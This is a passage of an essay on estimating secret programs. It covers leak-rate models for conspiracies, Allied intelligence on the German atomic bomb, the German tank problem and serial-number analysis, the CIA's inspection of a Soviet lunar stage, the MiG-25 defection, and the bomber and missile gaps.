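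### Estimating the rate from exposed secrets

Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, tried to estimate the rate from three secrets that insiders had exposed. For each one he took the number of people who might have known and the time until exposure, and assumed that the chance of exposure had reached at least 50% by then:

| Secret | People assumed to know | Years until exposure | Estimated yearly rate per person |
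|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM, a US internet surveillance program | 30,000 | 6 | 4 in a million |
| The Tuskegee study, which left Black men's syphilis untreated | 6,700 | 25 | 4 in a million |
| Flawed forensic work at the FBI | 500 | 6 | 245 in a million |

The highest rate is about 60 times the lowest. For a project with 5,000 insiders, the simple model gives a 2% chance of disclosure within a year at the lowest rate and 71% at the highest. This range is too wide to be very useful. Grimes used the lowest rate to test popular conspiracy theories, such as the claim that NASA faked the moon landings, and concluded that secrets shared by 1,000 or more people soon become untenable.

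The headcounts are the weakest part of Grimes's estimates. For PRISM, he deliberately counted the entire staff of the National Security Agency to get a minimum rate of exposure per person. In *The maths of the paper disproving conspiracy theories don't add up*, Robbins (2017) objects that the true number of people who knew could have been in the hundreds or even the tens. The time to exposure determines only the product of the number who knew and the rate per person, so if 300 people knew, the rate was 100 times higher than Grimes estimated.

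Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, points out that Grimes also introduced a bias in the other direction by using only secrets that came out. This makes the rate look too high, while counting whole organizations makes it look too low, and there is no way to tell which error is larger. Hagen also cites the philosopher M Dentith's objection that the people who exposed these secrets had not taken part in them. Edward Snowden, for instance, discovered the surveillance and then revealed it. Hagen accepts that they were insiders in that they worked for the organizations involved, but it is even harder to count the employees who could have made such a discovery than those who took part.

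Grimes also made a mathematical error: he used a formula for a constant rate in cases where the number of insiders shrinks. Soon after publication, a reader noticed that some of the curves showed the probability of past exposure falling over time, which is impossible (nmrqip, 2016, *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section*). Grimes fixed the error in March, and the results for groups of constant size did not change (Grimes, 2016, *Correction*).

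### Where the assumptions fail

Insiders do not act independently. Fuchs's sister helped him meet his courier, and Greenglass's brother-in-law, Julius Rosenberg, was also a Soviet spy. Loyalty and fear can also spread through a group, so that either nobody talks or several people do. Suppose there is a 50% chance that nobody in the 5,000-person project would ever talk, and a 50% chance that everyone is twice as likely to talk as before. The average rate of disclosure is the same, but the chance of at least one within a year falls from 39% to 32%.

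Workers also had unequal access to secrets. For the plutonium bomb design, N was the number of people who understood it or could get the documents, not all 125,000 people on the payroll. An outsider will usually know the size of the payroll much better than the number of people who know the secret.

The rate also depends on who is seeking the information. Soviet intelligence looked for sympathizers, trained couriers to meet them and had an ideology that appealed to some scientists. No one worked as hard to inform the American public, which learned of the project only when the government announced it. The public learned about Hall only in 1995 and about Seborer only in 2019.

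Finally, a disclosure exposes a project only if its recipients believe it. Moscow had the MAUD report for almost a year before Stalin ordered any work on uranium. If recipients believe only one disclosure in ten, the 5,000-person project's chance of exposure in a year falls from 39% to about 5%.

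## Tracking materials and scientists in the German atomic bomb program

The Allies had no spy in the German atomic project comparable to Klaus Fuchs, so they had to track its materials and physicists. They could easily tell that Germany was doing nuclear research, but had much more difficulty telling whether it was building the factories a bomb requires. Germany was not building them, and British analysts worked this out well before the Americans did.

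German physicists formed a research group called the Uranium Club in April 1939, and the army took over the work when war began in September. In December, Heisenberg calculated that a bomb would need hundreds of tons of nearly pure uranium-235, according to Plokhy's *Inside the International Race to Invent the Atomic Bomb*. By 1942 the army's weapons office had a much better estimate of 10 to 100 kilograms, according to Wellerstein's *Historical thoughts on Michael Frayn's Copenhagen* (2016). But in June 1942 the project's leaders decided that separating uranium isotopes would be too difficult in wartime. They turned to reactors that might power ships, as Houghton recounts in a dissertation on American atomic intelligence.

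The German project involved about a hundred scientists, according to The New York Review of Books. Heisenberg later put its total cost at about 5 million marks, roughly 2 million dollars at the prewar exchange rate, or about a thousandth of the Manhattan Project's cost. The physicists still had not got their first reactor to work when Allied troops reached the village of Haigerloch in southwestern Germany in April 1945.

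### Evidence that fitted either a laboratory or a factory

In 1940 Germany captured the Norsk Hydro plant in Norway, Europe's only producer of heavy water. British intelligence learned that the Germans were trying to increase its output. In December 1941 the American chemist Harold Urey brought news from Britain that the Germans were also making "heavy paraffin" from Norwegian heavy hydrogen, and Arthur Compton concluded that this could only be for a reactor.

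He was probably right, but a reactor can be a step toward a plutonium bomb or just an experiment. The quantities of heavy water were more informative. The Allies estimated that the plant produced 120 kilograms a month. The Haigerloch reactor held about 1.5 tonnes, roughly a year's output, and was still too small to sustain a chain reaction. Military History Now's *The Bomb That Wasn't Needed* (2018) adds that the heavy water was going to only two addresses, which also suggests laboratories rather than an industry.

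The Allies attacked the plant anyway. Norwegian commandos blew up its heavy-water cells in February 1943. In early April British intelligence estimated that the plant would be out of action for at least two years, then a day later revised this to more than one year before it was fully effective. But the Germans had repaired it by April. American bombers hit it in November, and in February 1944 a Norwegian agent sank the ferry carrying the remaining heavy water toward Germany.

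Evidence about uranium was even more misleading. Germany stopped exporting ore from the Czech mines in 1939, and Einstein cited the ban as a warning sign in his letter to Roosevelt that year. In 1940 Germany captured Europe's largest stock of uranium oxide, at a Belgian refinery. Major Horace Calvert opened an American atomic intelligence office in London in January 1944. He had his staff measure the ore piles at the Czech mines on successive aerial photographs to work out how fast the Germans were digging.

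Alsos, an American mission that followed the Allied armies to look for the German bomb, obtained better figures. In September 1944 an official of the Belgian mining company told Alsos officers that before the war Germany had bought less than a ton of refined uranium per month. Since June 1940 the company had shipped Germany more than 1,000 tons. By Ord's figures, that is about twice what the American plutonium program used, so an analyst who judged the German project by its uranium would have thought it enormous.

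But Germany got this uranium by conquering Belgium, and would probably have taken it even if it had wanted it only for research. If the chance of Germany seizing the stock were 95% with a full bomb program and 80% with only laboratory research, the likelihood ratio would be about 1.2, so the seizure would barely raise the odds of a full program.

Thorium caused a shorter scare. Alsos learned that Auer, a German firm that also processed uranium, had removed a French company's stock of thorium, a radioactive metal that a reactor can turn into bomb material. The mission's chief scientist, the physicist Samuel Goudsmit, explained in his memoir that Auer's managers wanted it for possible postwar products, including thorium toothpaste.

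### Evidence that could tell them apart

Separating isotopes took about 60% of the Manhattan Project's budget, according to Ord, so a German uranium bomb would probably have required very large plants. In the summer of 1942 Vannevar Bush, who led American wartime science, tried to find such plants by looking for their water and electricity supplies. He gave up in September. Germany had plenty of electricity, so a bomb plant could have used the existing grid. Bush also noted that Germany had expanded many power stations, but that none of the known additions was large enough to suggest a bomb plant. He drew no conclusion from this, though it was weak evidence against a large program.

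The physicists were easier to track than the materials. In 1940 Britain's MAUD Committee listed the German scientists a bomb project would need. British analysts then obtained German journals through neutral countries and searched university course lists for those names. A crash program takes physicists away from teaching, as Los Alamos did, so a professor who still gave his usual lectures was probably not designing a bomb.

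Suppose the chance that most of the leading physicists would keep teaching normally was 15% if Germany had a crash program and 75% if it had only a research effort. The likelihood ratio is then 0.2, so an analyst who started at even odds would put the probability of a crash program at about 17% after learning that most of them were teaching normally. These numbers are invented, but normal teaching was clearly much better evidence than the uranium.

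This method became less reliable as the war went on. Bombing damaged scientific institutes in Munich, Leipzig and Cologne, and the Germans began moving physicists to the countryside. In the spring of 1944 Paul Scherrer, a Swiss physicist who helped American intelligence, reported that they were building a laboratory near Hechingen, a small town in the south. The nuclear physicists who moved there from Berlin were escaping the bombs, but their move to a remote town looked a lot like the gathering of scientists at Los Alamos. General Groves had helped make the evidence harder to interpret by asking for some of the bombing, partly in the hope of killing scientists.

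German journals also carried useful evidence. R. V. Jones, a senior British scientific intelligence officer, learned of newly published nuclear research that the German authorities had held back for nearly two years. He concluded that Germany had pursued a bomb early in the war, decided it was impractical, and then let its scientists publish to get credit for their discoveries. Flerov had used similar reasoning when he inferred a secret bomb program from the absence of nuclear papers.

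Paul Rosbaud, a science editor in Berlin who spied for Britain, had sent reports that pointed to the same conclusion. Rosbaud knew many of the physicists personally, while Jones was working from a published paper, so the two sources were independent.

Another good test was to look for radioactivity in rivers. A large reactor needs a lot of cooling water, and Robert Oppenheimer suggested in September 1943 that agents could sample rivers some miles below any suspicious plant. No one could do this until Allied troops were close enough. In the autumn of 1944, Alsos officers collected water from the Rhine in the Netherlands and sent it to Washington. Goudsmit recalled that they added a bottle of French wine as a joke. The laboratory found nothing in the water but detected some radioactivity in the wine. Washington urgently asked for more wine, though the radioactivity was presumably natural.

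The clean water made it unlikely that Germany had a large reactor anywhere upstream on the Rhine or its tributaries. The test could not rule out a reactor on the Elbe or the Danube, and it would not have detected a small experimental reactor even on the Rhine. Missing a small reactor mattered little, though, because one could not have made enough plutonium for a bomb.

### Why London and Washington disagreed

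By early 1944 British analysts had largely concluded that Germany had no serious bomb program. They knew about the physicists, the uranium and the heavy water, but in nearly four years of looking they had found no link between these and large-scale industry, which was strong evidence against a serious program.

The Americans had at first estimated German progress from the progress of their own program. In June 1942 Compton warned Bush that, if the Germans knew what the Americans knew about plutonium, they could be dropping atomic bombs in 1943. Urey assumed the Germans had a one-year head start and estimated a similar date for their isotope separation plant. That December, Bush admitted that "almost no real information is available" but still thought Germany might be six months to a year ahead.

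One of the few specific reports was wrong. A son of the German physicist Friedrich Dessauer told an acquaintance of Szilard's that the Germans had achieved a chain reaction. Szilard passed this on to Compton in June 1942. By July, Compton was writing of "apparently reliable information" and guessing that a German reactor had been running for two or three months. The rumor probably gained authority simply because well-known scientists repeated it.

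Groves took charge of atomic intelligence in the autumn of 1943, and his staff remained worried about a German bomb. They knew a good deal about German rockets, because people could watch the test flights, but almost nothing about the bomb program. They took the lack of information as a sign that the program was especially secret. When German journals published papers on isotope separation and atomic physics, which American censors would have stopped, American analysts suspected a trick to make the Allies think that Germany had given up.

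Silence and publication in the journals can't both be evidence for a bomb program. Suppose an analyst gives the program a 50% chance of existing and considers silence and publication equally likely. If silence would raise the probability to 60%, publication must lower it to 40%, because the two resulting probabilities must average to 50%. Deception could make publication weaker evidence against a program. But the Americans treated every possible observation as a reason for concern.

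Niels Bohr, who reached the United States in December 1943, probably added to the alarm. He wrote after the war that Heisenberg had given him the impression that Germany was doing everything it could to build atomic weapons, and Houghton infers that Bohr told much the same to Major Robert Furman, who ran Groves's foreign intelligence. But Bohr had spoken to Heisenberg in September 1941, nine months before the Germans decided against a bomb. Wellerstein also warns that Bohr wrote his account long after the meeting and in anger.

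Groves did not rely on the British conclusion because, as he later wrote, without positive knowledge to the contrary it would have been "unsound and dangerous" to assume anything less than a full German effort (quoted by the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History). This worst-case assumption was a reasonable basis for hurrying the American bomb, though it did not describe the German program well. Groves also disliked depending on the British, and he used their intelligence service as a source but planned Alsos without them.

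Groves's staff also worried that even without a bomb, Germany could use a working reactor to produce radioactive material and drop it on cities or troops. Compton had warned in July 1942 that the Germans might do so within months, and some scientists sent their families out of Chicago because of a rumor that Hitler would attack the city on Christmas Day. For the Normandy landings in June 1944, the Americans gave Geiger counters to some officers and told army doctors to watch for radiation sickness.

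These precautions were cheap, and the threat was somewhat more plausible than a bomb. But Compton's warning assumed a 100,000-kilowatt German reactor, which would have been a major industrial plant. The lack of any sign of a German nuclear industry was therefore evidence against radioactive weapons as well.

### What Alsos found

Alsos began in Italy in December 1943 and learned almost nothing about a German bomb. In Paris in August 1944, Frédéric Joliot told its officers that the Germans had made little progress with uranium, but Goudsmit judged that Joliot didn't know what was going on in Germany. Joliot did confirm that German physicists had come to Paris to use his cyclotron, a machine for studying nuclear reactions. Groves took this as evidence that a German program existed. The visits also suggested that the program was small, since the Germans had needed to borrow basic equipment from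 a conquered country.

The mission's breakthrough came in Strasbourg, where several German nuclear physicists had been working at the university. Its commander, Boris Pash, entered the city on 25 November 1944 and found some of them at a hospital, posing as medical staff. They refused to talk, so Goudsmit and his colleagues read their papers. The papers showed that in August 1944 the Germans were still unsure how to design a reactor and had separated no useful amount of uranium-235. Goudsmit thought they had got about as far as the Americans had in 1940. The letterhead of Heisenberg's institute gave its new address and telephone number in Hechingen.

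Most of these papers were ordinary letters between colleagues, and their gossip and small indiscretions made them convincing. The writers had not expected Allied scientists to read them, and so many letters would have been very difficult to forge. The letters made it very unlikely that Germany was only pretending to be behind, but they could not rule out a second project run by people who never wrote to the physicists in Strasbourg.

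Bush was satisfied, and told Eisenhower's chief of staff that there would be no German bomb, so the general could take another couple of years to win the war if he needed to. Groves was more guarded, and wrote in March 1945 that the papers tended to confirm that the Germans were "now behind us". Rider Institute's *Forgotten Creators* (2025) includes a letter from that month in which the astronomer Gerard Kuiper, who worked for Alsos, wrote that the Allies could still lose "if certain high explosives are developed in time". Kuiper may not have known what the Strasbourg papers showed, since the mission did not tell all its scientists about its atomic work.

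In December 1944, American intelligence also sent Moe Berg, a former professional baseball catcher, to a lecture that Heisenberg gave in Zurich. Berg had a pistol and orders to kill Heisenberg if he became convinced that Germany was close to a bomb. The lecture was about an unrelated part of physics, but this was weak evidence that Germany was not close, because the head of a secret bomb project would be unlikely to discuss it in public. At dinner afterwards, Heisenberg said that Germany had almost certainly lost the war, and Berg did not kill him. The remark was stronger evidence than the lecture, since a man about to deliver an atomic bomb would probably have been more hopeful.

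In April 1945 an Anglo-American team found about 1,100 tons of uranium ore, most of it from Belgium, at a plant near Stassfurt in central Germany. Belgian shipping figures had left open what Germany had done with the uranium. The find showed that most of it had gone into storage and that no large separation plant or reactor had used it.

Later that month, Alsos reached Haigerloch and found the reactor in a cave under a cliff. The Germans had removed its uranium and heavy water and hidden them nearby. The reactor was too small to sustain a chain reaction, so the known German physicists could not have made plutonium in quantity. By then most leaders of American atomic intelligence no longer feared a German bomb, and Alsos was mainly trying to keep the uranium and the physicists away from the Soviet Union.

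### Farm Hall and the claim of a German test

In July 1945 the British brought ten of the captured scientists to Farm Hall, a country house in England, and secretly recorded their conversations. On 6 August the scientists heard that the United States had dropped an atomic bomb. Wellerstein's *What did the Nazis know about the Manhattan Project* (2013) quotes their first reactions. Heisenberg asked whether the announcement had used the word uranium. When the others said no, he said the bomb had nothing to do with atoms and suggested that some American amateur had fooled his own government. Walther Gerlach, who had directed the project in its last years, wondered whether the Americans had run a reactor long enough to extract a new element from it. Otto Hahn did not believe they had.

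The conversation is good evidence of how far the Germans had got, and it confirms what Alsos concluded about the project's progress. Scientists who had come close to building a bomb would have found it much easier to believe that the Americans had built one, and these men had had no time to agree on a story. What they later said at Farm Hall about their motives is less reliable. Within days, some of them were saying that they hadn't wanted to build a bomb for Hitler. Wellerstein finds no proof of this in the wartime record, and very few historians accept it.

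A few writers still argue that Germany got much further. In 2005 the German historian Rainer Karlsch claimed that a team under Gerlach and the physicist Kurt Diebner had tested a small nuclear device in Thuringia in March 1945. Rider Institute's *Forgotten Creators* (2024) also supports a more advanced program, and says that Alsos never properly investigated many of the relevant organizations, scientists and sites. This is a fair criticism of the search, since Alsos mostly followed a list of physicists the Allies already considered important.

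Most historians reject the claim that Germany set off a nuclear device in March 1945, because a nuclear explosion requires bomb material and Germany had no known way to make enough of it. The Velvet Rocket's *The Nazi Nuclear Program* (2009) takes German interest in nuclear weapons seriously but still concludes that Germany could not possibly have built bombs like those dropped on Japan. Gerlach and Diebner were also both at Farm Hall, where the British wrote the character sketches of them that open Walker's *Hitler's Atomic Bomb*. If they had set off a nuclear device five months before Hiroshima, Gerlach's puzzled questions about that bombing would be hard to explain. Wellerstein's *Bad history meets bad journalism* (2015) says he will listen to almost any theory about the German program but that "big claims need big evidence". In 2006 Germany's national metrology institute reported that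 soil from the alleged test site showed no sign of a nuclear explosion.

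## Estimating production from serial numbers and captured equipment

Allied analysts estimating German tank production had an easier problem than those searching for a German bomb industry, because they already knew that Germany was building tanks. In early 1943 a small group at the American embassy in London began estimating production from the markings on captured equipment. German records later showed that its figures were far more accurate than those of the main intelligence agencies. Captured equipment can also show what a rival is able to build, although that information is often years old.

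### The German tank problem

Suppose a factory numbers its tanks from 1 to N without skipping any. An enemy captures k of them at random, and the highest serial number among them is m. Statisticians call the task of estimating N from k and m the German tank problem.

N is at least m, and probably higher, because the last tank built is unlikely to be among those captured. France (2026), in *The German Tank Problem & Navigating by Scent*, gives a quick way to estimate how much higher. The captured numbers leave k gaps below m, counting the one below the smallest number. Together these gaps contain m − k numbers that nobody has seen, so the average gap is (m − k)/k, or m/k − 1. If the captures are random, the gap above m should be about as long as the others. Adding it to m gives:

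estimate of N = m + m/k − 1

If four captured tanks have the serial numbers 19, 40, 42 and 60, the gaps before them contain 18, 20, 1 and 17 unseen numbers, an average of 14. Adding that average to the highest serial number gives an estimate of 60 + 14 = 74 tanks produced.

Clark, Gonye and Miller (2021), in *Lessons from the German Tank Problem*, derive the same formula by counting how many of the possible samples have m as their highest number. These counts show that the highest number averages k(N + 1)/(k + 1), which for four tanks is four fifths of N + 1. Substituting the observed 60 for the average and solving for N gives 74 again.

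The formula ignores 19, 40 and 42. O'Neill (2022), in *The distribution of order statistics under sampling without replacement*, proves that once the highest number is known, the others add no information about the total. Given that the highest is 60, the other three are equally likely to fall anywhere below it, whether Germany built 60 tanks or 600. They are useful only for checking that the captures were random.

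The variance of the estimate is:

(N − k)(N + 1) / (k(k + 2))

Because N is unknown, an analyst has to use the estimate of 74 in its place, which gives a variance of 70 × 75 / 24, or about 219, and a standard deviation of about 15. When N is large, the standard deviation is roughly N/k, so capturing twice as many tanks roughly halves the error. The uncertainty is lopsided, because N can't be less than 60 but could be much more than 74. The chance that all four numbers would be 60 or lower drops below 5% only when N is above 125.

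An analyst can also apply Bayes' rule to the captured numbers. The simplest starting point is a flat prior, which treats every total as equally likely. For this case, Höhle and Held (2006), in *Bayesian Estimation of the Size of a Population*, show that the mean and variance have simple formulas. The mean is:

(m − 1)(k − 1) / (k − 2)

For the four tanks, the mean is 59 × 3 / 2 = 88.5, and Wikipedia's *German tank problem* (2024) gives the standard deviation as about 50. The mean is higher than the simple estimate of 74 because a flat prior gives very large totals the same weight as modest ones. After seeing the four numbers, this analyst still gives a 20% chance to more than 100 tanks and a 6% chance to more than 150, which raises the mean. The median is about 75, very close to the simple estimate. *A Bayesian treatment of the German tank problem* (Simon, 2023) recommends the median as the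 best single figure.

The Bayesian method also lets an analyst include other knowledge. If the factories could not have built more than 100 tanks, the mean falls from 88.5 to 73.

### What the London analysts found

*An Empirical Approach to Economic Intelligence in World War II* (Ruggles and Brodie, 1947) describes how the embassy's Economic Warfare Division used serial numbers. Before then, Allied agencies had mostly extrapolated from prewar production, or had counted German units and assumed that each had its standard equipment. Reports from secret sources and prisoners contradicted each other so badly that an analyst could find support for any figure, and usually chose one that seemed reasonable.

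The new estimates were much lower:

| Product and period | Serial-number estimate | Conventional estimate | German records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tanks per month, June 1940 | 169 | 1,000 | 122 |
| Tanks per month, June 1941 | 244 | 1,550 | 271 |
| Tanks per month, August 1942 | 327 | 1,550 | 342 |
| Tires per month, early 1943 | 175,500 | 900,000 to 1,200,000 | 186,100 (average for 1943) |
| Trucks, 1942 | 97,300 | about 200,000 | 79,827 |

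The conventional tank figures were between four and nine times actual production. Ruggles and Brodie blame a myth of German invincibility that grew out of the quick victories in Poland and France. The serial-number estimate for June 1940 was too high as well, by 39%, but the other two serial-number estimates were within about 10% of the true figures.

The comparison is slightly unfair to the conventional analysts, because the London group had better evidence as well as a better method. The analysts' tank figures date from August 1942, while the London group started work the following year and had log books and repair records captured in North Africa. Ruggles had also worked on the project himself, though he and Brodie report its failures openly.

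The group began with tires. British experts had recorded the markings on about 2,000 of them, and each tire had a maker's name, a serial number and a two-letter code for the month and year. Makers used the codes only to hide a tire's age from customers, and most were easy to break. Fulda, for example, used the twelve letters of "Fulda Munster" for the twelve months.

The month letters of Continental, the largest maker, were harder to decode. They could be arranged to spell Braunschweig, a city where it had offices, but when the analysts sorted the tires by serial number, the letters appeared in a different order. If the months had followed the spelling of the city's name, the serial numbers would have jumped around from month to month, with unused numbers in between. A larger sample showed that the gaps between one month's numbers and the next were no bigger than the gaps within a month,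 so the tires formed one continuous series and the serial-number order was correct.

The most useful serial numbers on tanks were those on the gearboxes, because each type of tank used only one or two unbroken series. One or two new tanks were then enough to update an estimate. By January 1945 the group knew how many Panther tanks Germany had built in November.

The group's most impressive result came from the wheels of two captured Panther tanks. Shortly before the Normandy landings, the Allied armies heard rumors that Germany was producing Panthers in large numbers. Each rubber tire on the wheels carried the number of the mold used to make it. The older tank's tires all came from one plant, and their mold numbers ran only from 1 to 9. The newer tank's tires came from three companies. One company's highest mold number was 77 in a sample of about 20, which gives an estimate of 80 molds by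 the tank formula.

British manufacturers told the analysts how many tires a mold could produce in a day. After allowing for spare wheels, the group estimated that Germany was building 270 Panthers a month by February 1944; the figure in German records was 276. The match was partly luck, since the calculation assumed the factories were using their molds at full capacity. But a comparison with the molds for other tanks gave a similar result, and even a much rougher estimate would have shown that the Panther was no longer rare.

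### When the assumptions fail

The tank formula assumes that serial numbers run in an unbroken sequence from 1. German tank chassis did not follow this rule. Mark II tanks, for instance, had numbers between 20,000 and 30,000, so an analyst who assumed that the series began at 1 would have added about 20,000 tanks that never existed. Clark and colleagues derive a version for an unknown starting number, based on the spread s between the highest and lowest captured numbers:

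estimate of N = s(1 + 2/(k − 1)) − 1

For the four tanks above, the spread is 41 and the estimate is about 67.

Skipped numbers are a bigger problem because they inflate production estimates. German planners started each new tank model at the beginning of a block of 100 numbers and often left the end of the previous block unused. The London analysts noticed this in the last two digits of the serial numbers. Among the Mark II tanks in their sample, 42% had numbers in the first quarter of a block and only 10% in the last. If the first quarters were full, Germany had used only about 60% of the numbers, and an estimate that ignored the gaps would have been about two thirds too high.

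The formula also assumes random capture. Aircraft tires made up nearly 60% of the first tire sample but only 15% of production, mainly because the British had collected so many from planes shot down over Britain. The analysts solved this by treating aircraft and truck tires separately. Each major manufacturer's share of the sample then matched its share of estimated production. This supported the estimates, because they were based on serial numbers, while the sample shares came from counting the tires found.

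The group was less successful with assault guns (guns mounted on a tank chassis). Allied field teams neglected to record the markings on these vehicles, and one collector had a reputation for being "Panther-happy". As a result, the group's estimates were 71% too low for 1942 and 62% too low for 1943. Its separate estimates of gun production reflected the true level, but it did not adopt them.

The first estimate of V-2 rocket production is the most worrying failure for anyone trying to assess a secret program. The group estimated that Germany had made at least 670 rockets by mid-September 1944, but the true figure was 1,900. Germany had numbered its experimental rockets in a separate series and used them up in tests, so none of them landed in England or Belgium. When the group counted only operational rockets, its estimates were never more than 17% off, and the last two were exactly right.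 But outsiders watching a new technology most want to count the early test models, which a rival usually keeps at home.

Serial numbers on components can also lead analysts to overestimate the output of finished weapons. The numbering of complete V-1 flying bombs was too complicated to use, so the analysts counted components and estimated that Germany had produced 18,000 bombs in June and July 1944. The true figure was probably no more than 6,000, because the factories lacked the sheet metal to assemble the parts. The analysts knew their estimate didn't fit the rate of launches, but couldn't explain why until later.

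Germany made little effort to disguise its serial numbers, which it needed for tracing faulty parts and ordering spares. After 1940 it replaced the names of tank makers with three-letter codes, but many firms kept their distinctive nameplates. Krupp's works at Magdeburg filed its name off the old plate and stamped the code over it. Simon suggests that a manufacturer could disguise the numbers themselves by drawing them at random from a range of a million and keeping a private list that matched each number to its tank. The formula would then estimate the size of the range and reveal nothing about production.

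The method needs a supply of captured objects, which American analysts lacked when they later tried to count Soviet long-range missiles. It is therefore much better at measuring a known program than at discovering a new one.

### The borrowed lunar stage

Markings can also identify a manufacturer. Before the V-2 attacks on England began, a test rocket fell in Sweden, and the London group obtained the parts. The group found more than 200 sets of markings but no maker's name. One inspector's stamp, number 109, also appeared on some heavy shells. By comparing the codes on those shells with those on older ammunition, the group traced a part of the rocket's exhaust to the Polte works in Magdeburg, and confirmed this after the war.

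The CIA later used similar methods on a Soviet spacecraft. Popular Science's *The CIA's Bold Kidnapping of a Soviet Spacecraft* dates the episode to between the end of 1959 and 1960, when a Soviet industrial exhibition was touring several countries. One exhibit was the upper stage of a Lunik, the American name for the first Soviet Moon missions. Finer (1967) recalls in *The Kidnapping of the Lunik* that it was assumed to be a model because the Soviets seemed unlikely to display real hardware, but some American analysts suspected it might be real.

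After the exhibition closed in one city, intelligence officers had about 24 hours alone with the stage. They found it was real, though the engine and most of the electronics were missing. They measured it and estimated the engine's size, but did not copy the markings accurately enough to identify the maker.

At a later stop, the CIA arranged for the stage to be the day's last load to the railway yard. A substitute driver took the truck to a rented salvage yard, where Finer and three other specialists opened the crate through its roof and photographed the markings. They had to cut a wire with a Soviet seal to reach one compartment, and colleagues duplicated the seal before morning. The truck was at the railway yard when the Soviet checker arrived at seven, and there was no sign that he or anyone else had noticed.

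Analysts used the markings to identify the probable producer of the stage, three suppliers of electrical parts and the system for numbering components. They also learned that this was the fifth stage produced. The tank formula gives an estimate of 9 stages from this one number, but the true total could plausibly have been from 5 to 100. The Soviets had chosen which stage to exhibit, so it was not a random sample. The producers' names were probably more useful than the number, because they gave other intelligence officers places to look.

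The CIA's *The Real Star Wars?* (2026) goes further, claiming that the inspection was important in working out the spacecraft's weight, power and payload limits, and so helped NASA set its goals. The measurements from the first visit probably contributed more to those estimates than the markings did. Finer was more modest about the overnight operation, and thought the experience of cooperation might matter more in the long run than the intelligence.

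Even with the stage available for study, much remained uncertain. A CIA scientific monograph that discusses the exhibited stage estimated that rockets of this type could put 5,000 to 10,000 pounds into a low orbit. It also explained that such powerful rockets allowed Soviet engineers to use readily available materials and instruments. The engineers could build lighter, smaller equipment when they needed to, but an analyst who saw only the heavy construction might have concluded that they lacked the ability.

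The CIA seems to have considered the method worth protecting. When it released Finer's article in 1995, it blacked out many references to factory markings and restored them only in 2020.

### The MiG-25 and the age of the evidence

On 6 September 1976 the Soviet pilot Viktor Belenko flew a MiG-25 jet to Hakodate, Japan. The CIA's *Former Soviet Pilot Viktor Belenko's Knee Pad Notebook with Flight Data* recounts that Japan, worried about its relations with Moscow, limited American access to the aircraft and then returned it in 30 crates.

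Western observers had feared the MiG-25 for about a decade. According to 19FortyFive's *A Russian Pilot Defected with Mach 2.83 MiG-25 Foxbat Fighter*, they had imagined a titanium fighter that could fly at three times the speed of sound and outclass anything else in the air. Examining the aircraft showed that it was a specialized interceptor with limited agility, and National Security Journal adds that its structure was mostly nickel steel. According to HistoryNet, its radar was full of vacuum tubes, had a range of only 56 miles, and could not detect aircraft flying below about 500 meters. Outsiders could observe the aircraft's speed from a distance, but they had to guess at its materials and electronics, and they overestimated both.

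American experts studied the MiG-25 for three weeks. Time's *Bonanza or Bust?* (1976) reported their surprise at finding a crude, early version of a 15-year-old design, and called it in many respects "a clinker". This was probably too harsh. The MiG-25 was a poor general-purpose fighter, but it was dangerous in the role the Soviets designed it for, which was shooting down the B-70, a fast, high-flying American bomber. Its steel could withstand the heat of high-speed flight, and its radar was powerful enough to overcome a bomber's jamming.

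A captured object shows what a rival could build when it was designed, which sets a minimum for the rival's present ability but not a maximum. The gap between past and present ability can be small or large. The London group's V-2 estimates appeared only about two weeks after the period they covered, because Germany was firing rockets soon after making them. Belenko's aircraft, however, could not show whether Soviet engineers had since developed a better radar. A released AI model has the same limitation if its developer is already using a stronger one internally.

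Belenko could help with more recent developments, and the CIA organized months of interviews with him. But Moscow knew which aircraft it had lost and could modify the others. It apparently never learned about the night in the salvage yard, so it had no similar reason to change how its factories marked spacecraft.

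## Projecting missile numbers from demonstrations and factory capacity

American analysts in the 1950s had no captured Soviet bombers or long-range missiles to study, so they projected the future Soviet force from a few bombers seen in flight, a few detected missile tests, and a rough knowledge of what Soviet industry could make. This method, capacity projection, estimates a rival's future weapons from what it could build rather than what it has been seen building. It led to the "bomber gap", a mistaken belief that the Soviet Union was pulling ahead in long-range bombers, and then to the "missile gap", the same belief about intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs). Soviet factories could probably have built the projected bombers and missiles, but Soviet leaders chose not to.

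### The bomber gap

On Soviet Aviation Day in July 1955, ten of the new Bison jet bombers flew past the reviewing stand at Tushino airfield in Moscow. Once out of sight, they turned around and flew past again with eight more, so spectators counted 28 aircraft when there were only 18. Western analysts extrapolated from the 28 and concluded that the Soviet Union would have 800 by 1960.

Going from 28 bombers to 800 in five years would take about 13 new ones a month. A large aircraft industry could manage that, and the United States built almost 750 B-52s, its own intercontinental bomber. If the analysts had counted 18 and scaled their forecast down in proportion, they would still have predicted more than 500, so the ten extra bombers in the count did less harm than the assumption that Soviet factories would build at that pace.

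The first photographs made the error worse. In July 1956 a U-2, a high-altitude American spy plane, photographed 30 Bisons at an airfield near Leningrad. Analysts multiplied that count by the number of Soviet bomber bases, but those 30 were the entire fleet, and the other bases had none. The London analysts had noticed and corrected a similar bias in their sample of tires. An NIE of November 1957 predicted 150 to 250 heavy bombers by 1958 and more than 600 by the mid-1960s.

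Later U-2 flights found little activity, and the CIA learned that the factories had slowed production. In April 1958 Sherman Kent, who ran the CIA's estimates office, wrote that the program seemed to be winding down. The Air Force suggested that the missing bombers were coming from factories at Kuybyshev, Kazan and Irkutsk, which no U-2 had photographed. In December 1959 a U-2 with a British pilot flew over the Kuybyshev factory and a major bomber base, and its photographs showed neither the bombers nor the capacity to build them.

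Two months later, in the CIA's *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964* (1960), the agencies expected only 135 heavy bombers of all types by the middle of the year. Soviet factories built 93 Bisons in all. The Bison fell short of its planned range and could not attack most of the United States and return, so the Soviets had little reason to build hundreds.

### What Sputnik showed about missiles

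On 21 August 1957 the Soviet Union launched what it announced as an ICBM test, and on 4 October a similar rocket put Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, into orbit. Sputnik shocked the American public but not American intelligence analysts, who had judged that a Soviet satellite was possible in 1957. Soviet officials had also announced plans for one. President Eisenhower correctly told the public that the launch was no surprise, but this reassured few people.

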